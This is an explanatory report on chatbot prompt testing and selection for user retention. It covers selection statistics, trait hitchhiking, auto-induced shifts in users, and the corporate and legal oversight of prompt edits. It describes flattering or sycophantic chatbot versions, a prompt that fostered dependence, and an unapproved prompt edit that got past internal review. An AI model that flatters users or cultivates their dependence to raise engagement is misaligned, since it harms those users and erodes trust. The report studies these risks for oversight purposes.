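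Chai's retention tests would not have detected this kind of harm, because they used new users, who had no earlier companion to lose. A new persona can clearly outperform the old one in such a test and still distress many existing users. To detect that distress, a company would have to include long-standing users in the test and measure their losses separately, since a large number of satisfied new users could easily hide those losses in the average.

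## How fast and how strongly prompt testing selects

Chai Research found 30-day retention tests too slow, so it cut its feedback loop to about three hours. How much such a loop can change a chatbot depends on how many rounds the company can run and how large an effect each round has. The cases show fairly clearly how long a round takes, and Ash's published figures allow a rough estimate of its effect.

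### Waiting for users

| Case | Step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ash, 2026 | Agents write new candidate prompts | About 1 hour |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Prompt patch, apparently without a live test | Hours |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unapproved prompt edit, until xAI restored the old prompt | 6 hours to just over a day |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Return to the previous weights | About 24 hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Prompt edits made on judgment | One every two days |
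| Ash, 2026 | Live test of new prompts | About 48 hours |
| Meta's AI characters, 2024–2025 | Live test of a retrained model | 7 days |
| Meta's AI characters, 2024–2025 | Full round of retraining, including the test | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Chai, 2023 | Live test of long-term retention | 30 days |
| GPT-4o, 2024–2025 | Interval between major updates | About 10 weeks |

A developer can change a prompt within hours only by skipping the live test. OpenAI patched ChatGPT's prompt the same day it judged the flattering update a failure. A prompt change with a live test takes about two days, twice as long as OpenAI needed to restore an entire earlier model.

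Ash's cycle takes about 49 hours, about 98% of which is spent waiting for users. These figures exclude clinical review because *SAGE* doesn't report how long it takes. If the agents could write prompts instantly, the cycle would still take 48 hours. At Meta, the live test took up less than a third of each round, so faster training would have helped.

More users would not shorten Ash's test either, because nobody can measure next-day return before the next day. The metric therefore limits how fast a company can test prompts. It could fit about 180 cycles of Ash's length into a year, but only 12 if it waited for 30-day retention. This gives companies a strong reason to prefer quick proxies, whether or not they are good.

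A company can also predict some results instead of waiting for them. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes training experiments on Ash that replay the beginnings of the same 1,500 real conversations under every condition and use a model to estimate retention. The training combines retention with signals of users' welfare, which limit how the chatbot may raise retention. Predicting retention is quicker than measuring it in a live test, but it depends on the prediction being right, which it wasn't for Meta's version 12.

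### How many bits a test supplies

Paleka rated the pressure from A/B filtering as low because each proposed update yields one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. This is correct as an upper limit for a test of one candidate, which the company either adopts or rejects. A test of Q candidates against the incumbent has Q + 1 possible outcomes, so its limit is:

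information per test ≤ log₂(Q + 1) bits

Testing three candidates at once gives at most 2 bits of information, or two thirds of a bit per candidate. Ash's eight cycles tested 19 candidates, one to three at a time, so the results could provide at most about 14 bits.

The limit counts possible outcomes and ignores noise. If three candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent, chance picks the winner, and the 2 bits carry no information about quality. When true effects vary with standard deviation τ and measurements have standard error s, and both follow normal distributions, one measurement carries this much information about the true effect:

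½ log₂(1 + τ²/s²)

Ash's 19 candidates had an estimated τ of 1.88 points and an average s of 3.05 points, which gives 0.23 bits per candidate, or about 4.4 bits in total. This total treats the candidates' errors as independent, even though candidates in the same cycle shared a control group. Paleka's estimate is therefore about four times too high for a test as noisy as Ash's.

Training can use far more feedback than prompt testing. Chai's scoring model learned from 50 million labelled partial conversations, each of which could supply up to one bit of information. But a few bits can have large effects, because the candidates already contain the work of whoever wrote or trained them. OpenAI's test in April 2025 compared a handful of models, so choosing HH took at most two or three bits, yet it changed the default chatbot for hundreds of millions of people.

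### The expected gain per cycle

For a company, the more useful quantity is how much the chosen prompt really improves retention. Suppose that candidates' true effects have an average of μ. Measured effects then vary with standard deviation √(τ² + s²), and the best of Q measurements exceeds the average by e times that amount, where e is the expected maximum of Q draws from a standard normal distribution. Only a share τ²/(τ² + s²) of this lead is real, the same weight that the correction for the winner's curse applied to Ash's results. Multiplying the two gives:

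expected true gain = μ + e · τ² / √(τ² + s²)

For three candidates, e is 0.846. With Ash's estimated μ of 1.02%, the gain is 1.02 + 0.846 × 3.53 / 3.58, or about 1.85% per cycle.

| Set-up | s | Expected true gain per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidates, Ash's figures | 3.05 | 1.85% |
| Three candidates, four times the users | 1.53 | 2.26% |
| Three candidates, no noise | 0 | 2.61% |
| Six candidates, same total number of users | 4.03 | 2.03% |
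| Three candidates, μ = 0 | 3.05 | 0.83% |

Choosing among the three candidates adds only 0.83 of the 1.85 points, about half of what it would add without noise. The rest comes from μ, so better candidates would help at least as much as better tests.

The formula also gives a higher expected gain for many quick tests than for a few careful ones. If users arrive at a steady rate, one eight-day test includes four times as many users as a two-day test and has an expected gain of 2.26%. Four two-day tests in the same period would together give about 7.6%. A company interested only in retention should therefore accept noisy results and start the next test, though this could produce up to four sets of side effects instead of one.

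These calculations assume that the company always promotes the best-scoring candidate. Ash's incumbent stays if no candidate beats it, but with three candidates this would happen only about 6% of the time. The calculations also assume that every cycle offers equally good candidates and that gains last and multiply, which is more doubtful. The easiest improvements probably come early, so the real gain per cycle should fall. For Ash's 19 candidates, the formula predicts a total gain of about 14%, close to the corrected estimate of 13.2%. This agreement is not independent support, because both calculations use the same μ and τ.

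### Searching with thirty scores

Ash's promotion rule does not use the losing scores, whereas ReElicit, the prompt optimizer that Lin and colleagues published in May 2026, learns from them too. Each run in their experiments had a budget of 30 evaluations, five for starting prompts and 25 for five rounds of five new prompts.

In each round, the language model proposes several sets of prompt features, such as how strictly a prompt controls the format of an answer. It rates the prompts on these features without access to their scores, so the ratings can't simply copy the results. ReElicit keeps the feature set that best predicts held-out scores. The statistical model, a Gaussian process, also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, so it can pick feature combinations that look promising or under-explored. The language model then drafts new prompts, rates them, and revises those that miss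 the chosen combination.

Lin and colleagues tested ReElicit on ten sets of questions covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, usually with 30 runs per set. In pairwise comparisons among ReElicit and four other methods, ReElicit matched or beat the other method 81% of the time on average, and the runner-up did so 58% of the time. The margins were often small, and on school mathematics ReElicit and one other method both reached 83.3% accuracy. Performance dropped most clearly when the researchers removed the revision step or chose features at random instead of statistically.

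For a company that has to wait for user data, the main attraction is that prompts are tested in batches. If each batch took 48 hours to test live, a full run would take 12 days, compared with 60 days for testing the same prompts one at a time. If the score were 30-day retention, the run would take six months instead of two and a half years.

It is less clear that the method would search as well on live users. The experiments used fixed questions and settings that made the model's answers repeatable, so a prompt's score contained almost no noise. In Ash's tests, the noise was 1.6 times as large as the real differences between prompts. By the earlier formula, 30 scores that noisy would provide only about 7 bits of information, which is little for learning which features matter.

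The method also works best when prompts with similar meanings get similar scores. *SAGE* measured this on its three benchmark tasks. When the task was labelling financial terms, the accuracy of different prompts stayed correlated over about four times as great a distance in meaning as on the other two tasks. *SAGE* didn't measure this for retention on Ash, so it is unclear whether a search there could predict much about one prompt's retention from another's.

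A better search is also more likely to worsen qualities that the score doesn't measure. Lin and colleagues warn that their method could over-optimize a poorly specified metric and weaken safety, fairness or privacy constraints that the metric does not include.

### Traits carried along

A trait can spread under selection without contributing to the score, if it tends to occur together with something that does. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

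change in average trait = Cov(ω, z) + E[ω · Δz]

Here z is the amount of the trait in a variant, and ω is the factor by which selection multiplies that variant's share. The covariance term is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to gain share. The other term measures changes within a variant, such as when the same prompt produces more flattering replies after the company replaces the model. When a prompt test has a single winner, ω is zero for every other variant.

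Their experiment used training rather than prompt changes. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, most of which came with an answer suggested by another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no suggestions, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end.

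The result raises a concern about chatbots. Users are presumably right about most of what they say, so agreeing with them correlates with being correct. Even a metric that rewarded only accuracy could therefore favor a chatbot that agrees too readily.

The same reasoning gives a rough figure for a prompt loop. Assume that a trait such as agreeableness has a correlation of 0.3 with candidates' true effects on retention. With three candidates per cycle and Ash's noise, the expected change is:

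0.3 × e · τ / √(τ² + s²) = 0.3 × 0.846 × 0.525 ≈ 0.13 standard deviations per cycle

Over eight cycles, the trait moves by about 1.1 times its standard deviation among candidate prompts. If the standard deviation for the rate of sycophantic messages is one percentage point, that rate rises by about 1.1 points. For comparison, the rate for Ash's incumbent prompt in cycle 4 was 2.7%.

The correlation of 0.3 is invented. The calculation also assumes that the traits are normally distributed, that candidates on average have as much of the trait as the incumbent, that each new prompt fully inherits the trait, that the correlation stays constant, and that no gate removes extreme candidates. The experiments by Soubki and colleagues suggest that a constant correlation is unlikely. In a second experiment, they tracked features inside a model during training, and those initially correlated with reward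 stopped moving after three to five steps, although the model's accuracy kept improving.

At first, chance would move the trait more than selection would. Each winner differs from its predecessor by about one standard deviation in a random direction, so after eight cycles chance would typically have moved the trait about 2.8 standard deviations (√8), and selection 1.1. Because random changes partly cancel while selected ones add up, selection would overtake chance after about 56 cycles, or almost four months at two days per cycle. A company that checked its chatbot after eight cycles could easily miss the trend.

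Slingshot scored every candidate for both sycophancy and retention, so it could look for a correlation between them. It would probably miss a true correlation of 0.3, because noise in the retention scores would shrink it to about 0.16, and with 19 candidates the standard error is roughly 0.24.

A single bad candidate can do more damage than this gradual drift. Without Ash's sycophancy gate, "Conversational brevity" could have done so, but a gate can stop only traits that the company measures.

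### Selecting for changes in users

The arithmetic so far treats users as fixed. A prompt could also raise its score by changing its users, for example by making them more dependent on the chatbot. This would be an auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as a recommender changing which users it has or what they like. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how selection can favor such changes even when the learning program itself takes no account of the future.

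The experiments had two levels. In the inner loop, a program learned only from its immediate results. In the outer loop, a procedure called population-based training ran several such learners side by side, regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and made random changes to their settings.

In one test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point in the current round and gained it a full point in the next. An agent that considers only the current round should defect, and without the outer loop the agents almost always did. With the outer loop and a large population, they often learned to cooperate. Agents that happened to cooperate had better scores when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

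The researchers then simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic and affected how often that type of user came back. Adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further and narrowed the audience more quickly towards a single type of user. The simulation shows that adding a selection step can increase the use of whatever influence is available. It can't show how easily real people change, because the researchers built the possibility of influence into it.

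In a prompt loop, the A/B test acts as the outer loop. The model's weights stay fixed, so the model doesn't learn from its users, but the test can still favor a prompt that changes those users. With Ash's metric, a change in users counts only if it happens quickly enough to bring them back the next day. A 30-day test would also count changes that take weeks, such as growing attachment. Longer tests are usually better at exposing novelty effects, but they also give a prompt more time to raise its score by changing users.

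Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, a remedy that moves learners between copies of the environment so that none can benefit from its own earlier influence. It worked well in the simple tests but not in the simulated recommender. Slingshot similarly assigns users to new groups in every cycle. If a candidate makes people more dependent, the next cycle spreads those people across all the arms. This removes any advantage a candidate would gain from slow changes in users, but not from changes that take effect within the 48 hours.

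A prompt can also affect its score by changing what people ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that draft emails for 100 users each. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the better model's drafts are more often excellent, so users start to bring it harder problems. In the second round it gets 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the weaker model gets 10 difficult and 80 routine. The better model succeeds more often on difficult requests and equally often on routine ones, but over both rounds it averages 81.1%, compared with 86.7% for the weaker model. An A/B test based on usable drafts would therefore pick the weaker model.

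The same effect could reward a chatbot for steering people towards easy conversations. Li recommends reporting which kinds of request each version received and how well it handled each kind. A company can also run both versions on the same stored requests, as the training experiments on Ash do. If a prompt wins the live test but not this comparison, part of its lead may come from a change in what users do. Li supports the argument with mathematics and has not tested it on live users.

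### What evidence would show it

A company could find out whether a prompt changes people by randomly assigning users to the old or new prompt for several weeks, then giving everyone the same one. Any remaining difference between the groups in how often they return, what they ask for or how attached they feel would have to come from their experience with the earlier prompts.

Showing that selection favors such changes is harder. A company would need to measure the lasting effect of many candidates on users and check whether those that changed users more were also more likely to be promoted. A more direct test would run two loops on separate groups of users, one promoting the candidate with the best retention and the other promoting a candidate at random. If users changed more under the first loop, and the difference remained after everyone moved to the same prompt, selection would be the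 likely cause.

None of the most closely related experiments from 2025 and 2026 included a selection loop, but they show that a chatbot's manner can change its users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomized trials with 3,534 people, in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity, rather than its prompt, to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks with relationship-seeking AI, people's desire to keep using it became detached from how much they enjoyed it, and they gained no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

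Users' enjoyment and attachment were highest when the model sought a relationship only moderately, so a loop that selected for enjoyment might stop there. It is unclear where a loop that selected for retention would stop, because retention presumably tracks how much users want to use the chatbot more closely than how much they enjoy it.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers five studies with 3,075 participants. In the study that tested for lasting effects, people in the AI conditions asked an assigned chatbot for advice every other day for three weeks. If the effect described in the title also makes people more likely to return to the chatbot, a retention test would favor flattery because it makes dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. The studies did not select chatbots by retention, so this link is still a guess.

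Simulated users would make a full experiment much faster, but they don't seem to react as people do. *PRISM-X* (2026) scored models and users for sycophancy at each turn of a conversation. A more sycophantic message from either side predicted a more sycophantic reply from the other when the users were real people, but models became less sycophantic after simulated users became more so. A simulated test could therefore make a prompt look stable when it would lead to mutual flattery with real people, so a reliable experiment would still have to wait for live users.

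## Who checks a prompt change

A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot can rewrite its system prompt without outside approval. Several safeguards could catch a harmful edit, but some apply only to new models, and others take effect only after the change reaches users.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Does a prompt edit trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Before release | Only if company rules require it and staff follow them |
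| Gate on live-test results | After test users, before everyone else | Only if the company tests the edit |
| Staged rollout | After the first group, before the rest | Only if the company chooses to stage the edit |
| System card (a report on a new model's tests and risks) | When the model comes out | Usually not |
| Public behaviour specification | Before release, as a standard for staff | No |
| Published prompt | At or after release | Yes, if the company publishes that version |
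| Outside monitoring | After release | Only if the text or the behaviour visibly changes |

Only internal review can stop a bad edit before any user receives it, and it fails if one person can get around it, as xAI says happened in May 2025. A gate on live results acts only after some users have received the edit. For example, Slingshot could reject Ash's flattering "Conversational brevity" prompt only by scoring messages already sent to users in that test arm.

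Some faults are too rare for a pre-release review to find. If a new prompt causes a harmful reply in one conversation out of 10,000, staff would have to read about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply. A staged rollout, which gives the change to a small share of users first, produces that many conversations quickly, but users would receive the harmful reply in about three of them.

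Companies write system cards for new models, so the cards don't cover later prompt edits. Anthropic, for example, revised the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 three months after releasing the model.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose

Anthropic dates each published version of Claude's core prompt, so outsiders can compare versions. By November 2025 the Future of Life Institute had counted three updates each for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. That count apparently included the original prompts, since Willison found only two later changes for Opus 4. The published updates are less frequent than Ash's two-day cycles, though Anthropic may edit its unpublished versions more often.

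The published dates and texts make it easy for outsiders to monitor changes. Willison set up a program that checks Anthropic's pages once a day and records any differences. An OpenAI model summarizes them, partly because Willison does not trust Claude to summarize its own instructions. For Fable 5.1, the summary included the deletion of the rules against encouraging users to keep talking. This kind of monitoring can report a change within about a day, but only after the change has reached users.

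The published text can also mislead, because it is incomplete. The prompt for Fable 5 allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive person after a single warning. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 omits this procedure, so a reader comparing the two would conclude that Anthropic had dropped it. But Anthropic had apparently moved the rules for ending conversations to one of the unpublished blocks that the model described to Willison. The rules against encouraging users to keep talking could likewise have moved to unpublished text, or Anthropic may have decided that training had made them unnecessary.

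Anthropic's published system prompts also omit the descriptions that tell Claude how to use its tools, as Willison noted in April 2026. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork either. Tool descriptions can affect conversation as well as technical tasks. Instructions for a memory tool, for example, could influence how often Claude brings up a user's past.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, instead of ChatGPT's prompt, and keeps dated versions with a log of changes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on October 29, 2026, organized around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company dropped most of its style rules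 and added guidance on using past chats and memories. It kept the principle that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

The Spec now has fewer style rules, so an edit to ChatGPT's tone is less likely to contradict it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objected that OpenAI had treated whole sections on loving humanity and being curious as style and cut them back. Mowshowitz otherwise found the new version similar to the old one, with the "red-line principles" unchanged.

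These principles include a commitment, described in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), never to use system messages in the company's own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. The Spec also commits OpenAI to optimizing responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

Both commitments are useful because they restrict the company as well as the model. But outsiders can't check the first without ChatGPT's system messages, and because it covers only what OpenAI does "intentionally," an accident like xAI's faulty code update of July 2025 wouldn't violate it. The second lets OpenAI decide which time is beneficial. It also refers to time on the site, whereas the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 reportedly did better on a different usage measure, how often people came back.

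Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from several departments approves changes. This process covers the Spec's rules but not each prompt edit that is supposed to follow them. The Spec also describes only the model, not other parts of the product such as memory, custom instructions and monitoring.

OpenAI tests how well its models follow the Spec, including the guidance on personality and tone. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant. Because GPT-5.3 Instant still fails about one test in six, a single reply that breaks the Spec is weak evidence that a recent prompt edit caused it. The Spec also usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models, so a model may break a rule it has not yet been trained on. The tests would be more useful for oversight if OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's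 full prompt before and after each edit and published the difference.

OpenAI's release notes announce some prompt changes without giving the wording, and the company published part of a preset's prompt only after retiring the preset. Google provides even less information about prompt changes. Its model cards for Gemini have the same limitation as system cards. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, found that neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI had provided system prompts by March 2026.

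In their regular disclosures, all three companies leave out the prompt variants they tested against each other, so outsiders can't learn from these disclosures which alternatives a prompt beat, by how much, or on what metric.

### What European law covers

| Rule or inquiry | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to prompt changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Took effect February 2, 2025 | Covers harmful manipulation but does not mention prompts |
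| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary; enforcement of the related law due from August 2, 2026 | Requires signatories to give regulators the system prompt |
| US order on AI for government use | Signed July 23, 2025; guidance lapses in December 2027 unless extended | Lets agencies ask vendors for system prompts |
| New York's AI companion law | Took effect November 5, 2025 | Requires crisis protocols and reminders |
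| California's SB 243 | Took effect January 1, 2026; annual reports due from July 2027 | Requires crisis protocols and reminders |
| FTC orders to makers of companion chatbots | Issued September 11, 2025, for a study | Ask about characters and engagement |
| FTC probe of Anthropic and OpenAI | Under way; confirmed in October 2026 | Concerns safety incidents and safeguards |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers techniques that distort behaviour as well as those meant to, and a recital adds that the company need not have intended the harm.

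This matters for prompt loops because selection can favor a manipulative line that nobody wrote for that purpose. It is less clear whether such a line would count as "purposefully" manipulative. The harm requirement is also hard to meet. A chatbot that delays a goodbye by a minute or two would probably not meet it, though one that deepened a vulnerable person's dependence over months might. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but no regulator has to approve a prompt in advance.

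The code of practice is more specific about prompts. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show they comply with the Act by following the code or in another way. The code's safety chapter applies only to models that pose a systemic risk, mostly the largest ones. The chapter names four risks, including the manipulation of human behaviour and opinion, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. For each model the chapter covers, a signatory must send a report that includes "the system prompt" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models.

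The code does not specify which prompt it requires, although a company may use many prompts with one model. Chan, a research fellow at the nonprofit GovAI, argues that the code requires the prompts for all of the company's own systems that use the model, including its website, mobile apps and API. The report is meant to help the AI Office judge whether the company's safeguards fit the risks, and a single prompt could be misleading. For instance, Grok 4's chat prompt told it to pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint when users tried to force a partisan answer, but its API prompt did not. An official who read only the chat prompt would wrongly think the API version had the same protection against manipulation.

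This is Chan's interpretation, not an official one. Even if the AI Office adopts it, it may not cover every version that users receive. Two arms of an A/B test run in the same app, as do eight presets, so a company could submit only the default prompt and consider the app covered. Chan also doubts that the code generally requires prompts from outside developers who build on a company's model. That would leave out many companion apps, and Ash's own model is probably too small to qualify.

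Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a signatory must update its report if it has reason to believe that a change has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The Code's examples of such changes include further training, new tools and more computing power for answering, but not a new prompt. The list is not exhaustive, so a prompt edit that made a model far more manipulative could still count. If the signatory made such a change deliberately, it would have to finish the update and the underlying risk assessment before release. This is the only rule in the table that could require a formal risk assessment before a prompt edit reaches users.

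An ordinary change in warmth would rarely qualify, since a company would have to conclude that it threatened the whole safety case. Otherwise, a signatory must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A loop as fast as Ash's could complete about 90 cycles in that time, and the AI Office might learn only about the last prompt.

The code may be more useful after an incident. Signatories must report a death involving their model within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15. They must also investigate the causes, including the inputs that led to the model's output, and a system prompt is one of those inputs. But these requirements would not help with small harms to many people, which may never produce an identifiable incident.

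The public would see little of this. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### American rules and inquiries

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, vendors can disclose system prompts to show that they are open about any ideological judgments in their models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the guidance that followed in December, made this disclosure optional. Agencies must ask vendors for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users and a way to send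 feedback. They may also ask for system prompts if they think they need more information.

The guidance lists system prompts under "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities", although rewriting a prompt involves no training. The classification could matter in practice if an agency asks for prompts once, when it buys the model, and treats them as fixed. A footnote suggests that agencies consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components, but a reworded prompt probably would not count. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the new requirements in May.

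The neutrality rule has an exception for partisan judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user", so a vendor could argue that a slanted prompt is acceptable if users can read it. The rule also covers only what agencies buy, which may differ from the public product. When The New York Times tested Grok in 2025, the version sold to businesses was more neutral than versions with xAI's public prompts.

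New York and California regulate companion chatbots directly. Both require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the companion is not human, and California requires break reminders for users the company knows are minors. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations, while in California people harmed by a violation can sue.

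Neither law requires companies to test or disclose their prompts. A company that deleted its crisis instructions could be in violation the same day, but one that made a character more possessive would probably break neither law as long as the protocol and the reminders still worked. An early version of the California bill would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage engagement. Legislators removed that requirement and the part most relevant to selection for engagement before the bill passed.

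In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they develop and approve characters, how they make money from engagement, and how they test for harm before and after release. Full answers would show whether the companies compare a character's effect on revenue with its effect on users. But the orders are for a study that need not lead to enforcement, and the agency generally keeps individual companies' answers confidential.

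A separate FTC probe began in summer 2026. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency is investigating possible consumer protection violations and reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. The requested documents could include records of prompt edits if an edit contributed to an incident. The 42 state attorneys general who subpoenaed OpenAI in June asked specifically about sycophancy and retention, so they seem more likely than the FTC to obtain test results like those for HH.

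### What stricter review would cost

Stricter review would delay urgent repairs as well as harmful edits. If OpenAI had been required to run a two-day live test of its April 2025 prompt patch, it would have finished restoring the previous model before it could deploy the patch.

Prompts also supply facts that a model cannot know from training. In August 2026 Willison quoted a notice in Claude's prompt about US export controls, which had led Anthropic to suspend access to two Claude models in June. The notice includes an instruction not to deny these events, which happened after the model's training data ended. If the notice had needed weeks of review, Claude would have given users wrong answers about its own availability in the meantime.

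A useful review can be quick. A second employee could have read the instruction that apparently made Grok bring up South Africa and rejected it within minutes. More time does not guarantee a better result. Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code passed several weeks of testing and still turned out to be harmful.

A company could therefore adjust its review to the kind of edit. It could restore a recently approved prompt immediately. In an emergency, it could release new wording after a second person had read it, then withdraw that wording after a few days unless it passed the full tests. Otherwise, a hurried fix could become permanent without ever passing them. Edits meant to increase retention are rarely urgent, so they could always wait for the full tests.

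Publishing prompts doesn't delay changes, but it shows only the wording, not the reason for it. For example, outsiders can see that Anthropic deleted Claude's rules against encouraging users to keep talking, but not whether a retention test led to the deletion. Publishing full prompts can also help people get around safety instructions, and it lets competitors copy useful wording. And a company can stop publishing at any time, as SpaceXAI apparently did after November 2025.

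### Proposals for better records

DiResta's proposed public history of prompts would give the dates and wording of every company's edits. The European code already requires a changelog explaining how and why a signatory updated its report, but the log goes to the AI Office and covers changes to the report, not every prompt edit. To help trace a harm to its cause, a log would need the exact time of each edit, the share of users who received it, and any test arms and presets it affected. A company could record these details even for passages it kept secret.

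A log is useful only if it matches what the model receives. Willison proposed that xAI update its published prompts automatically. Chan suggests that the AI Office ask companies whether the prompts they submitted are still current, and compare those prompts with ones that outsiders have extracted, though extracted text can be wrong. The office could also request records of how a company prevents unauthorized edits. Chan argues that such controls could count as safety measures, because without them someone might remove an instruction to refuse requests about weapons.

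Fewer people have called for disclosure of the metrics that decide prompt tests. Breunig wanted to see the data behind Anthropic's deletion, and Li wants companies to break down test results by kind of request. Slingshot has already published much of this in *SAGE*, which gives the retention gains for each promoted prompt and the sycophancy rate of a rejected one, without printing the full prompts. If a large company objects that competitors could learn from its retention figures, it could give those figures to a regulator and publish only the name of the deciding metric and the results on safety and sycophancy.

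Holdout groups kept on an older prompt are a standard tool in A/B testing, but none of the rules above require them. Large companies could hold out a very small share of their users. At a service with 800 million users, a 0.1% holdout would contain 800,000 people. If 1% of them, or 8,000 people, and 8,000 other users answered a wellbeing questionnaire, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. That is roughly a quarter of the smallest difference that Ash's four-week study could reliably have detected between two prompts.

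People who answer questionnaires may differ from those who ignore them, and a prompt could affect who answers. Slingshot's objection to leaving users on a worse prompt also applies. A company could partly address it by giving the holdout group every safety fix and withholding only changes meant to raise engagement or adjust the chatbot's tone.
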